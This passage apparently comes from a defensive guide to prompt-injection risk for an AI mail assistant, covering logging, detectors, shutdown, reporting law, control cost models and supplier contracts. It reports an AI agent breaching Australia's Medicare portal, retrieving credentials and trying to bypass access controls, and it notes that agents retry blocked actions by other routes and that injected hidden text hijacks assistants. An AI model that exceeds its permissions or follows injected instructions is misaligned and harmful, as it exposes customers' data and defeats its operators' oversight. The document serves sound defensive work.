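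| Approver | The clerk's name, the time and a copy of the approval screen | What the clerk knew |
| Versions | The model, standing instructions and tools in use | Whether a recent change caused the problem |

The log has to keep the text exactly as the model received it, because a clerk who opens the original email won't see instructions written in white on a white background. It should also include tool calls that the database or payment system rejected. These calls caused no harm, but they may be the first sign that someone is testing the assistant.

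Full logs are large and repetitive, so important entries are hard to find. They also contain customers' letters and addresses, so the firm has to restrict access to them and decide when to delete them. Deleting them after 30 days would protect customers' privacy, but the firm couldn't reconstruct an incident it discovered after 54 days. One compromise is to delete routine message text early and keep tool call records for longer.

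### Why a hijacked agent looks normal

An ordinary database log records which account did what. If the assistant looks up a customer's address, the entry might read "mail-assistant, read record 4982, allowed". The entry is the same whether that customer asked about her parcel or an attacker asked for her address.

A hijacked agent runs on its usual server, uses valid credentials and calls tools that it calls every day. It therefore leaves none of the clues that often expose a thief using an employee's password, such as a login from another country. As ASD's ACSC and its partners note of their purchasing agent, this delays detection.

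The firm can fix much of this by recording who made the request as well as which agent acted on it. An entry such as "Mail-assistant, for the sender of message 8812, read record 4982" lets software check whether record 4982 belongs to that sender. The mail program has to supply the message number, because a model under an attacker's control could give a false one.

Each agent also needs its own identity and keys. If a translation agent and a refund agent share an account, an investigator can't tell which of them made a payment. Logs from the tools' side are useful too. The mail server's log would have shown the extra copy sent by the fake Postmark package, but the agent's own log would not.

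### Rules, unusual behaviour and a second model

Rules are the simplest way to detect a problem. The firm could raise an alarm when a reply contains an address from another customer's record, or when the database rejects three lookups in an hour. It could also add an invented customer to the database and raise an alarm whenever anyone opens that record, since no real task requires opening it. Rules are cheap and easy to explain, but they only catch problems that somebody foresaw.

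Software can also learn what is normal and flag departures from it. If the assistant usually looks up 200 records a day, 290 would raise an alarm even though the limit is 300. This can catch attacks that nobody described in advance, but it misses an attacker who takes one record a day. It also raises false alarms when lookups rise for ordinary reasons, as in January, when customers return Christmas presents.

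A second language model can judge meaning, so it could compare the customer's message, the proposed reply and the firm's policy, and detect that a question about a lamp has led to an answer about somebody's home. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions, and using several independent monitors that check the agent's reports against system logs. Independence matters because the second model may read the same injected text as the first, and that text could mislead both if they come from the same developer.

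### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop receives 24,000 messages a year, a quieter mailbox than the one with 200 replies a day, and 24 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. This sounds accurate, but most of its alarms will be false:

- real alarms: 24 × 0.95 = 22.8
- false alarms: 23,976 × 0.01 = 239.8
- all alarms: about 263, of which about 23, or 8.7%, are real

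The reason is the base rate, the share of messages that are malicious before anyone tests them. Only one message in 1,000 is malicious, so even a small error rate on the other 999 produces more alarms than the attacks do. Changing the detector's two rates shows which one matters more:

| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
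| 95% | 1% | 22.8 | 239.8 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 24.0 | 239.8 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 22.8 | 24.0 | 49% |
| 30% | 1% | 7.2 | 239.8 | 2.9% |

Catching every attack hardly raises the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms to a tenth makes about half of them real. In the last row, attackers have found wordings that the detector usually misses, as they did with the input filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. The total falls only from 263 alarms to 247, so the firm couldn't tell from the alarm count that its detector had stopped working and would have to send itself test attacks to find out.

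For this shop, 263 alarms a year, or about five a week, is manageable. At ten minutes each, they would take a clerk 44 hours a year. The greater danger is that after ten false alarms the clerk will expect the eleventh to be false too. At the same rate, an agent that makes a million calls a year would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and checking them would be a full-time job.

The firm can also look for the harm itself, rather than malicious text, by using a rule that compares each reply with the sender's own record. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the message. If 5% of the 24 attacks succeed, only about one a year leads to a harmful call. The rule would also raise few false alarms, because legitimate replies almost never contain another customer's address.

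### Ranking tool calls for review

When there are too many alarms to check, a reviewer can start with the most suspicious. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well software can rank proposed tool calls for this purpose.

STARS gives each call two scores. One depends only on the tool, including its permissions and where it came from, so the refund tool always gets the same score. The other depends on what the user asked for, whether the call contains sensitive details, how trustworthy the earlier tool results were, how risk has built up over the previous steps, and whether untrusted data is flowing into a dangerous action. The software then combines the two in a weighted average.

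Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 tool calls. They kept the 450 calls that involve indirect prompt injection out of the data used to tune the system, and tested it on these and on 450 calls of more familiar kinds. Suppose a reviewer has time for only 45 calls from each set. The precision they report implies roughly these numbers of dangerous calls found:

| How the reviewer picks 45 calls | Indirect injection (164 dangerous calls) | Familiar kinds (76 dangerous calls) |
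|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 8 |
| By the tool's score | 4 | 9 |
| By the situation's score | 24 | 8 |
| By both | 25 | 9 |

For injections, ranking calls by the tool alone was worse than picking at random, since an attacker can do harm through a tool that looks harmless. Adding the situation to the score clearly improved the ranking, but the reviewer would still miss 139 of the 164 dangerous calls. On familiar kinds of dangerous calls, the combined score was no better than the tool's score. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the situation in addition to screening tools beforehand, and don't claim that scoring can replace screening.

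The benchmark has weaknesses too. Its target risk scores come partly from a formula that uses the attack type, the context and the tool's permissions, which overlap with the evidence STARS uses. More than a third of the injection calls were dangerous, compared with one message in 1,000 at the shop, so a reviewer there would find far fewer real cases among those ranked highest.

Turning the scores into automatic decisions involves a large trade-off. With one configuration, STARS caught 16% of the malicious calls in the injection set, blocked no harmless ones and let the agent complete 89% of its tasks. With another, it caught 52% but blocked 34% of the harmless calls, and the agent completed only 51% of its tasks. The ranking was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the weights and thresholds.

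### Detecting the problem before it is too late

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes before the harmful action or while the firm can still undo that action. An overnight check is fast enough for refunds that the shop holds until the next morning, but the detector has to examine each reply before the mail server sends it.

A detector also makes delaying replies practical, because the server could hold only the replies to the 263 messages a year that raise an alarm. Each year, about 240 honest customers would wait a few hours longer for a reply, and about one malicious message would still get through.

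Late detection has some value even when the firm can't undo the harm. A woman whose address has reached a violent former partner can go somewhere safe if the firm tells her the same day. The firm can also fix the weakness before the next attack. In the Medicare case, an alarm during the run might have stopped the model before it retrieved any files. Eight weeks later, OpenAI could only investigate and notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, which then had to fix the flaw.

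### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to have a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Like the permission limits, that switch has to work outside the model. For the mail assistant, the response could go like this:

1. The mail program stops passing messages to the assistant, and the payment system and database reject its calls.
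2. The login service revokes the assistant's credentials, along with any it has passed to other agents. Otherwise, someone who has copied them could carry on without the assistant.
3. An employee saves the logs and a copy of the assistant's notes before anyone changes them.
4. Clerks cancel pending refunds, restore altered delivery addresses and ask people who received someone else's data to delete it. The last of these depends on their honesty.
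5. The firm removes the injected text from everything the assistant might read again.
6. The assistant restarts with fewer permissions, after the firm has tested it with the text that caused the trouble.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong, because the assistant's notes may contain the instruction. The firm could restore the notes from before the attack, but only if it knows when the attack began. Recording which message each note came from is more reliable, because an employee can then delete every note based on message 8812. The firm also needs to remove the instruction from the original email and any customer record that contains it, or the assistant will pick it up again.

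ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and that they rehearse their response. An automatic stop is fast, but if any suspicious message shut down the whole assistant, an attacker could keep it offline by sending one every hour. The firm could instead have an alarm disable the refund and lookup tools but let the assistant keep answering questions about opening hours.

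### Reporting duties and their deadlines

Few of the rules on reporting mention agents. Most depend on who suffered what harm, and some depend on who built the software:

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the regulator; without undue delay to the people concerned if the risk to them is high | May 2018 |
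| NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | October 2024, through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
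| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of these systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread harm | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers of these models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
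| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's 2026 Omnibus set the two dates for high-risk systems when it postponed the rules on them. The earlier date covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers a shop's mail would normally be in neither group.

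The GDPR is the most important of these laws for the shop. If the assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, the shop has 72 hours after becoming aware of the leak to notify the regulator. It can report what it knows at first and add details later. It also has to tell the customer without undue delay if the stranger might be dangerous to her. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only when the risk is high.

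California's and New York's laws on frontier models cover agents only through the companies that develop the models, and are meant for disasters. California's SB 53, for example, covers loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. Every US state also has a data breach law, which applies whether a person or an agent leaked the data. These laws mostly protect particular combinations of data, such as a name with a social security or bank account number. California requires companies to tell its residents about a breach within 30 days, but not if only names and postal addresses leaked.

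### An injection that leaks nothing

Suppose a hidden paragraph makes the assistant request another customer's address, and the database blocks the request. The injection worked on the model, but nobody gained access to personal data, so the shop would have no duty to report it under the GDPR. Even if the shop were in a sector that NIS2 covers, one blocked lookup wouldn't be a significant incident, though the shop could report it voluntarily. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems and the two state laws wouldn't apply either.

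The Cyber Resilience Act is the exception, because its duty to report flaws doesn't depend on data loss. If the shop had bought the assistant as a product and an attacker had exploited a flaw in it, the maker might have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. It's less clear whether a model's general tendency to follow injected text counts as such a flaw. If it does, makers would have to report successful injections constantly. If it doesn't, the duty would cover only specific defects, such as a missing check on recipients. A shop that built its assistant only for its own use has no such duty, because it isn't selling a product.

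The GDPR's definition of a breach also includes loss and alteration of data, so the GDPR could apply if the injected text had made the assistant delete or alter customers' records, even if no data left the firm. The firm also has to document breaches that are too minor to report to the regulator.

### Voluntary reports

Even when no law requires a report, the firm can tell the supplier, who can then protect every customer using the same product. A useful report includes the injected text, the steps to reproduce the attack, the versions in use and the relevant log entries, with customers' data removed. Security researchers usually agree to keep the details private until a fix is ready, often for up to 90 days.

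A flaw in a product can also get a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. EchoLeak has one. Other firms can use the number to check whether they run the affected version. CVE records work badly for prompt injection in general, because each one describes a defect in a particular product.

Incident databases accept a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm from AI systems whether or not anyone can identify a flaw, so it would accept an event like the gym case. Many entries come from press reports, so the number of entries partly reflects what journalists found interesting. If firms also submitted failed attacks, researchers would have better evidence of how often agents encounter injections, but firms have little reason to publish incidents that embarrass them.

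### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

None of these duties fits the Medicare case well. Most fall on the organisation that suffers a breach or on the maker of a faulty product, but here a company's agent had broken into someone else's system. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that it was up to them whether to tell the victim.

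OpenAI reported the breach 29 days after documenting it. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, according to Information Age's reconstruction from documents tabled in parliament. The agency informed ASD's cyber security centre the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

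OpenAI's emailed notice was still inaccurate after a month of checking. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, says the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. The error matters because an organisation that knows its credentials are exposed can replace them at once.

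The account of the other websites also changed. Australia's deputy prime minister at first called the model's activity on three other government sites "entirely normal". IT-Online reports that OpenAI later found its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

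Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". NIS2 already requires an early warning within 24 hours and a full report within a month of the main notification. An early warning will sometimes be wrong, but it lets the recipient start searching its own logs while the sender is still investigating.

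In November Albanese announced that Australia would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their systems. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches carried out by their agents.

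## Comparing the controls on one agent

Architectural limits, confirmation and monitoring act on different parts of a risk, so the firm needs a common measure to compare them. Expected loss works because it falls when harm becomes either less frequent or less costly. All figures for the mail assistant in this comparison are invented.

Suppose attackers send the assistant 24 malicious messages a year. Twelve try to make it leak another customer's record, which would cost the firm 20,000 euros, and twelve try to get a false refund of 500 euros. Each succeeds 5% of the time:

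- leaks: 12 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 12,000 euros
- refunds: 12 × 0.05 × 500 = 300 euros

The expected loss is 12,300 euros a year, and leaks make up almost 98% of it. If the attempts are independent, the firm has a 54% chance of a year without a leak. In a year with a leak, it loses at least 20,000 euros.

### Each control on its own

As an architectural limit, the mail server could send any reply that uses a customer's record only to the email address in that record. If an attacker asks for another customer's home address, the reply goes to that customer instead of the attacker. If data can't leave any other way, this limit prevents the leaks but not the 300 euros of false refunds.

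With confirmation, a clerk reviews refunds and sensitive replies and stops 70% of the harmful ones. The remaining 30% cost 3,690 euros a year. The assistant makes 6,000 approval requests, which take the clerk 25 hours at 15 seconds each.

Monitoring lets the firm recover every false refund and warn customers quickly after a leak. The quick warning cuts the cost of each leak by 40%, to 12,000 euros. With 0.6 leaks a year, the firm still expects to lose 7,200 euros a year.

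However, monitoring leaves the chance of at least one leak in a year at 46%, while the reviewer lowers it to 17%. A firm that cares about its customers as well as its costs should compare the controls on both cost and the chance of a leak.

The order of the controls also depends on what the assistant can do. It reverses for refunds alone, where monitoring leaves no loss, the reviewer leaves a loss of 90 euros and the recipient limit leaves the full 300 euros. The limit would not reduce losses for an assistant that pays refunds but can't open records.

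### Combining the controls and changing the inputs

To combine two controls, we can multiply their effects. The reviewer cuts the number of leaks from 0.6 to 0.18 a year, and monitoring cuts the cost of each to 12,000 euros, so together they leave 2,160 euros. The table gives the expected loss in euros a year for each combination, first with the original figures and then with one input changed:

| Controls | Original figures | 240 attacks a year | Reviewer stops 20% | 10% chance of another route |
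|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,300 | 123,000 | 12,300 | 12,300 |
| Recipient limit | 300 | 3,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Reviewer | 3,690 | 36,900 | 9,840 | 3,690 |
| Monitoring | 7,200 | 72,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Limit and reviewer | 90 | 900 | 240 | 450 |
| Limit and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 720 |
| Reviewer and monitoring | 2,160 | 21,600 | 5,760 | 2,160 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 216 |

The last column assumes that the reviewer and the monitoring software can both see the other route. If that route is an image that the customer's mail program loads automatically, the reviewer may miss it. The limit and the reviewer would then leave 1,290 euros instead of 450.

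The recipient limit is the best single control in every column, and it beats the reviewer and monitoring combined. It would fall behind the reviewer only if more than 28% of leaks went through another route.

The ranking of the reviewer above monitoring is easier to reverse. Monitoring leaves the smaller loss if the reviewer stops fewer than about 41% of harmful actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6%, so the reviewer's second place is very uncertain.

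With ten times as many attacks, the loss under each control is ten times as large and the controls rank in the same order, but the increase can change whether a second control is worth paying for. The clerk's 25 hours cost 750 euros at 30 euros an hour. If the firm already has the recipient limit, adding the clerk prevents 210 euros of losses with 24 attacks a year and 2,100 euros with 240.

The other controls take time too. Monitoring takes 44 hours at the false alarm rate calculated earlier. The recipient limit takes 20 hours if 240 customers a year write from an address that isn't on record and a clerk spends five minutes on each. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a similar limit, which allowed payments only to known payees. With it, the agent completed 80% of ordinary banking tasks instead of 100%, because the limit blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. Both models in that test had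 already resisted every attack without the limit, so adding it reduced the number of tasks completed without preventing any attacks.

### When two controls share an assumption

The zeros in the table are correct only if data has no other route out and the firm recovers every refund. Multiplying the effects is also valid only if the controls fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates how much independence matters with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail in the same cases.

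Suppose an attacker persuades a clerk to replace the email address on another customer's record with his own. He then writes to the assistant, posing as the customer, and asks where the parcel is going. All three controls fail because they compare the address on the assistant's reply with the false one on record. The mail server sends the reply, the reviewer approves it, and the monitoring software raises no alarm.

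If a tenth of the leaks that would succeed without controls worked this way, the three controls together would still leave losses of 1,200 euros a year. That is more than five times the 216 euros in the table, which assumes that a tenth of leaks get past the limit but that the other two controls still work. Notifying the old address of any change and waiting a few days before using the new one would help, but a fourth check of the same address wouldn't.

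*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this kind of overlap for automated checks on agents' actions, using 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the models both missed the same action 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

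Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

layers = ln(share that all the checks miss) ÷ ln(geometric mean of their separate miss rates)

For the two language models, this gives ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. For the rules and one model, it gives about 2 layers. The second language model added only about a third of a layer, probably partly because some actions are hard for any model to judge.

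Improving one check may not improve the combined result. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that three language models together had missed. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in an area they weren't written for, so a check that works independently of the others is of little use if it performs poorly. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt, or human reviewers. One model referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person, and five of the study's conclusions depended on whether those referrals counted as stopped.

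The 10% chance of another route needs similar care. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports that models often retry a blocked action by another path, such as writing a file through the terminal after the file tool rejects it. If another route exists, it may therefore work nearly every time. The 10% then describes the firm's uncertainty about whether its system has such a route. It probably doesn't, but if it does, the limit prevents almost none of the leaks. The firm would learn more by testing for other routes than by refining the percentage.

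### A healthcare assistant scored with attack-defence trees

A firm without figures for losses and attack rates can still compare how much harder its controls make an attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) makes this comparison for a modelled healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and calls outside tools.

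Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to those records. As in Van hamme and colleagues' trees, the easiest option sets the difficulty where an attacker has a choice, and the hardest step sets it where several steps are required. They also attach each control to the steps it affects, which makes these attack-defence trees. They separate the preconditions of an attack, such as taking over a user's account, from its execution, such as sending the injected prompt.

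Each step gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

The last four terms are fixed weights for how close the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, what access it needs, and whether someone else has to act. An easy attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user gets the maximum score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the ratings from published flaws that resemble each step.

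A control changes one or more of the ratings. If cleaning the incoming text makes an injection difficult instead of easy, the complexity weight falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score from 3.89 to 2.22. If a person must also approve the action, the user interaction weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 1.62.

For prompt injection that alters medical advice, they list five ways to gain control of the text reaching the model, including malware on a user's computer and a stolen access key. They then compare four sets of controls. The final score adds 3.60 for the harm and rounds up, and the cost levels run from 1 for a small configuration change to 4 for an organisation-wide programme:

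| Controls | Preconditions | Execution | Whole path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and mark the text | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

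Protecting only the users' computers achieves little, because the attacker can take over an account instead. Protecting all five ways in also lowers the execution score, since Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that injection becomes harder once most ways in are difficult. Adding human approval, a level 4 cost, doesn't improve the path's score, because the preconditions already keep it at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact medical actions.

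They also score attacks on the program that coordinates the assistant's tasks. Restricting and checking what that program may run lowers the path's score from 3.89 to 1.62, at cost levels 2 to 4. Protecting its preconditions as well raises the lowest cost level to 3 but doesn't change the score.

### Why monitoring has no effect on these scores

In this method, monitoring never changes exploitability. An alarm that goes off after a leak doesn't make that leak harder to carry out, so none of the four weights changes. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat logs, alerts and later audits as measures that shorten an attack and limit the loss, but they keep the harm part of the score fixed, so monitoring doesn't change that part either. The monitoring that saves the mail assistant's owner 5,100 euros a year would therefore not change the score.

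That is reasonable for a measure of the attacker's effort, but a firm that used it to set its whole security budget would spend nothing on monitoring. An alarm that blocks a call before it runs should count as well, because it can stop the attack.

The scores have other limits:

- They aren't probabilities. A fall from 3.89 to 1.62 doesn't mean that attacks succeed 58% less often, so the firm can't convert it into euros.
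- Human approval always changes the same weight by the same amount. A reviewer who stops 70% of harmful actions and one who stops 20% get identical scores.
- Before treatment, 13 of the 15 attack branches score 7.5, although their causes and remedies differ. Nagaraja and Bahsi advise using the scores to compare treatments, not as absolute measures.
- The cost levels are ranges, not totals. Protecting all five ways in takes six controls at levels 2 to 3, yet it can look cheaper than the single level 3 control for users' computers.

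The credit they give to cleaning and marking text is also doubtful. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke a defence that marks text, so calling an injection "difficult" after such a step may overstate the protection.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's preconditions require the attacker to gain control of the prompt channel even for indirect injection, which fits the mail assistant poorly because anyone can email a shop. Stronger logins and protected computers wouldn't stop an attacker from hiding a paragraph in a complaint. The precondition score would therefore stay near its maximum for the shop, and only controls on the execution step could lower the path's score.

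Taking the lowest score on a path also leaves out the extra difficulty of getting through two hard steps. If we read the scores as probabilities, this rule would fit controls that always fail together. Multiplying the effects, as in the shop's table, fits controls that fail independently. Real combinations will usually be in between, as Yang's was.

### Experiments that combine the controls

No published experiment appears to have measured architectural limits, confirmation and monitoring on the same tasks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) comes closest. On 13 tasks with 12 tools, it compares permission checks, human approval and taint tracking, which records whether an agent has read untrusted text. It doesn't test detection and recovery after the fact.

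The permission checks were tested with two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, each facing 156 attacks. Behind the strictest checks, the models proposed the attacker's tool call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. All the successes came from one task, where the agent was allowed to write a report and the injection made it write a false one. The lack of successes on the other tasks is partly due to the test's design, because the strictest checks permit exactly the actions that the test counts as authorised.

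The results for human approval come from a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls at first, and each earlier request multiplies that share by 0.93. After ten requests it has fallen to 44%, before any allowance for fatigue from ordinary work. Against a model entirely under the attacker's control, the simulation gave these results, with harm on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Defence | Average harm | Runs with a severe action |
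|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 100% |
| Reviewer and taint tracking, no permission checks | 10.00 | 100% |
| Strictest permission checks | 0.69 | 0% |
| The same, plus approval of the most dangerous actions | 0.69 | 0% |
| The same, plus approval of lesser actions after the agent has read untrusted text | 0.26 | 0% |

Requiring a reviewer to approve the most dangerous actions prevented no further harm, because the permission checks had already blocked every harmful one. The reviewer helped only with actions that the checks allowed, such as writing a report. Without permission checks, the attacker kept asking until the reviewer made a mistake. Refusing every request after the first in a run cut the average harm from 10 to 2.25, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

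The mail assistant's figures have the same weakness, because they are based on one approval request per attack. If the assistant can send five harmful requests and the clerk has a 70% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, there is an 83% chance that at least one gets through. The payment system should therefore block further refunds on an order after the first refusal.

Aljumaily and colleagues also found that a firm can unintentionally make its controls depend on each other. With weaker permission checks, they reduced the reviewer's work by sending all but the most severe actions for review only if taint tracking flagged them. Severe actions took place in 1.5% of runs when the tracking worked and 7.7% when it failed. When the reviewer also saw less severe actions regardless of tracking, the rate was 1.7% in both cases.

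Other experiments cover only part of the comparison. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) combines approvals, a policy layer and a sandbox, and reports that attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%. Without the sandbox it was 30.8%, so a good part of the improvement came from the operating system's sandboxing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the AgentDojo benchmark to compare several architectural limits, with attack success between 0.6% and 3.1%, but includes neither confirmation nor monitoring. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the same benchmark and adds approval to its permission checks, but the approval is simulated.

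### The three kinds of control side by side

The burdens of the controls are harder to compare than their effects, because they fall on different people. For the mail assistant, confirmation mostly burdens clerks, while limits mostly burden programmers and those customers who make unusual requests.

| | Architectural limits | Confirmation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Which harmful actions are possible, and how large they can be | How often a proposed harmful action goes ahead | How long harm continues, and how much the firm can recover |
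| What it assumes | The rules cover every route, and the records they rely on are correct | The reviewer sees the real action, can judge it and has time to do so | The logs are complete, and someone acts on an alarm in time |
| How it fails | Another route out, a false entry in a trusted record, or a harmful action that the rules permit | Habit, repeated requests, or harm spread over several harmless-looking steps | Late or missed alarms, too many false ones, or harm that nobody can undo |
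| What it costs | Design and upkeep, and legitimate requests that the software refuses | Staff time for every request, and slower work | Storage, staff time for alarms, and customers' data kept in logs |

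## Sharing the risk through contracts and insurance

Sharing a risk means arranging for someone else to bear part of the financial loss, usually a supplier under a contract or an insurer under a policy. If the mail assistant sends a woman's address to a stranger and an insurer pays half of the shop's 20,000-euro loss, she is still harmed and the shop still has its legal duties. She will probably also blame the shop, because its name was on the email.

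Sharing also leaves the number of leaks unchanged, unless the contract or policy gives somebody a reason to improve the controls.

### Who can prevent the loss

Six parties may be involved when an agent does harm, and each can change something different:

| Party | What it can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model follows injected text | Which records and tools a buyer connects |
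| Agent vendor | Default permissions, approval screens and logs | Whether a buyer loosens the defaults |
| Tool supplier | What the tool does when called | Which calls the model makes |
| Deploying firm | Tools, data, limits and monitoring | How the model was trained |
| User | The request, and sometimes the approval | Text that outsiders have hidden |
| Affected third party | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

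Legal economists argue that a loss should fall on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. For the leaked address, that is probably the shop, which could have limited replies to the address on record. This would have taken about 20 hours of a clerk's time a year. The developer can make thousands of assistants more resistant at once, but it doesn't know that this one can open every customer's record. With the fake Postmark package, the publisher could have prevented the loss by leaving out one line of code, but the publisher is an anonymous thief, so victims are unlikely to collect damages.

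The woman whose address leaked could do nothing to prevent it, and she isn't a party to any of the contracts.

### What the large providers' contracts cover

A liability cap is the most that one party has to pay the other, however large the loss. An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. The standard terms of the large providers combine low caps with narrow indemnities:

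| Terms | Most the provider pays the buyer | Outsiders' claims the provider covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement of May 2025 | What the buyer paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Fees for the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
| Anthropic, beta services | $1,000, or 12 months' fees if lower | None |
| Google Cloud, pre-release products | $25,000, or the agreement's usual cap if lower | None |

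If the shop pays 3,000 euros a year for its model, it could recover at most 3,000 of the 20,000 euros that a leak costs. To recover even that, it would have to show that the developer had broken the contract or was otherwise liable. Anthropic provides its service "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which exclude compensation for lost profits, goodwill and data. OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, but a model that sometimes follows hidden text may still match it.

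OpenAI's cap has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If OpenAI fails to maintain the security measures it promised, the buyer can also claim indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise excludes, but the total still can't exceed the cap. ConductAtlas' archived copy of *OpenAI Business Terms* still excluded indirect losses in August 2026.

Buyers also have to indemnify the providers, and the caps don't apply to these indemnities. The shop has to cover claims against OpenAI that relate to applications the shop has built on the service, which would include the mail assistant. Anthropic requires buyers to cover claims related to their inputs, meaning whatever they or their users submit to the model. The shop's program submits every incoming email, so an attacker's email would probably count as the shop's input. If the woman sued Anthropic because its model had followed the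 hidden paragraph, Anthropic could ask the shop to defend the case and pay any damages, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of contract.

None of these clauses mentions injected instructions. The closest is OpenAI's, which disclaims liability for third-party content and for security failures that such content causes. This might cover a malicious email, depending on how a court reads "third-party content".

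### What the contracts require of the buyer

Providers have been more explicit about agents' actions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for what agentic features do and share on the customer's behalf. The customer must also set suitable limits, review actions and communications, monitor payment accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. Anyone who connects ChatGPT to an outside application does so at their own risk. Anthropic leaves the buyer to decide where human review is appropriate.

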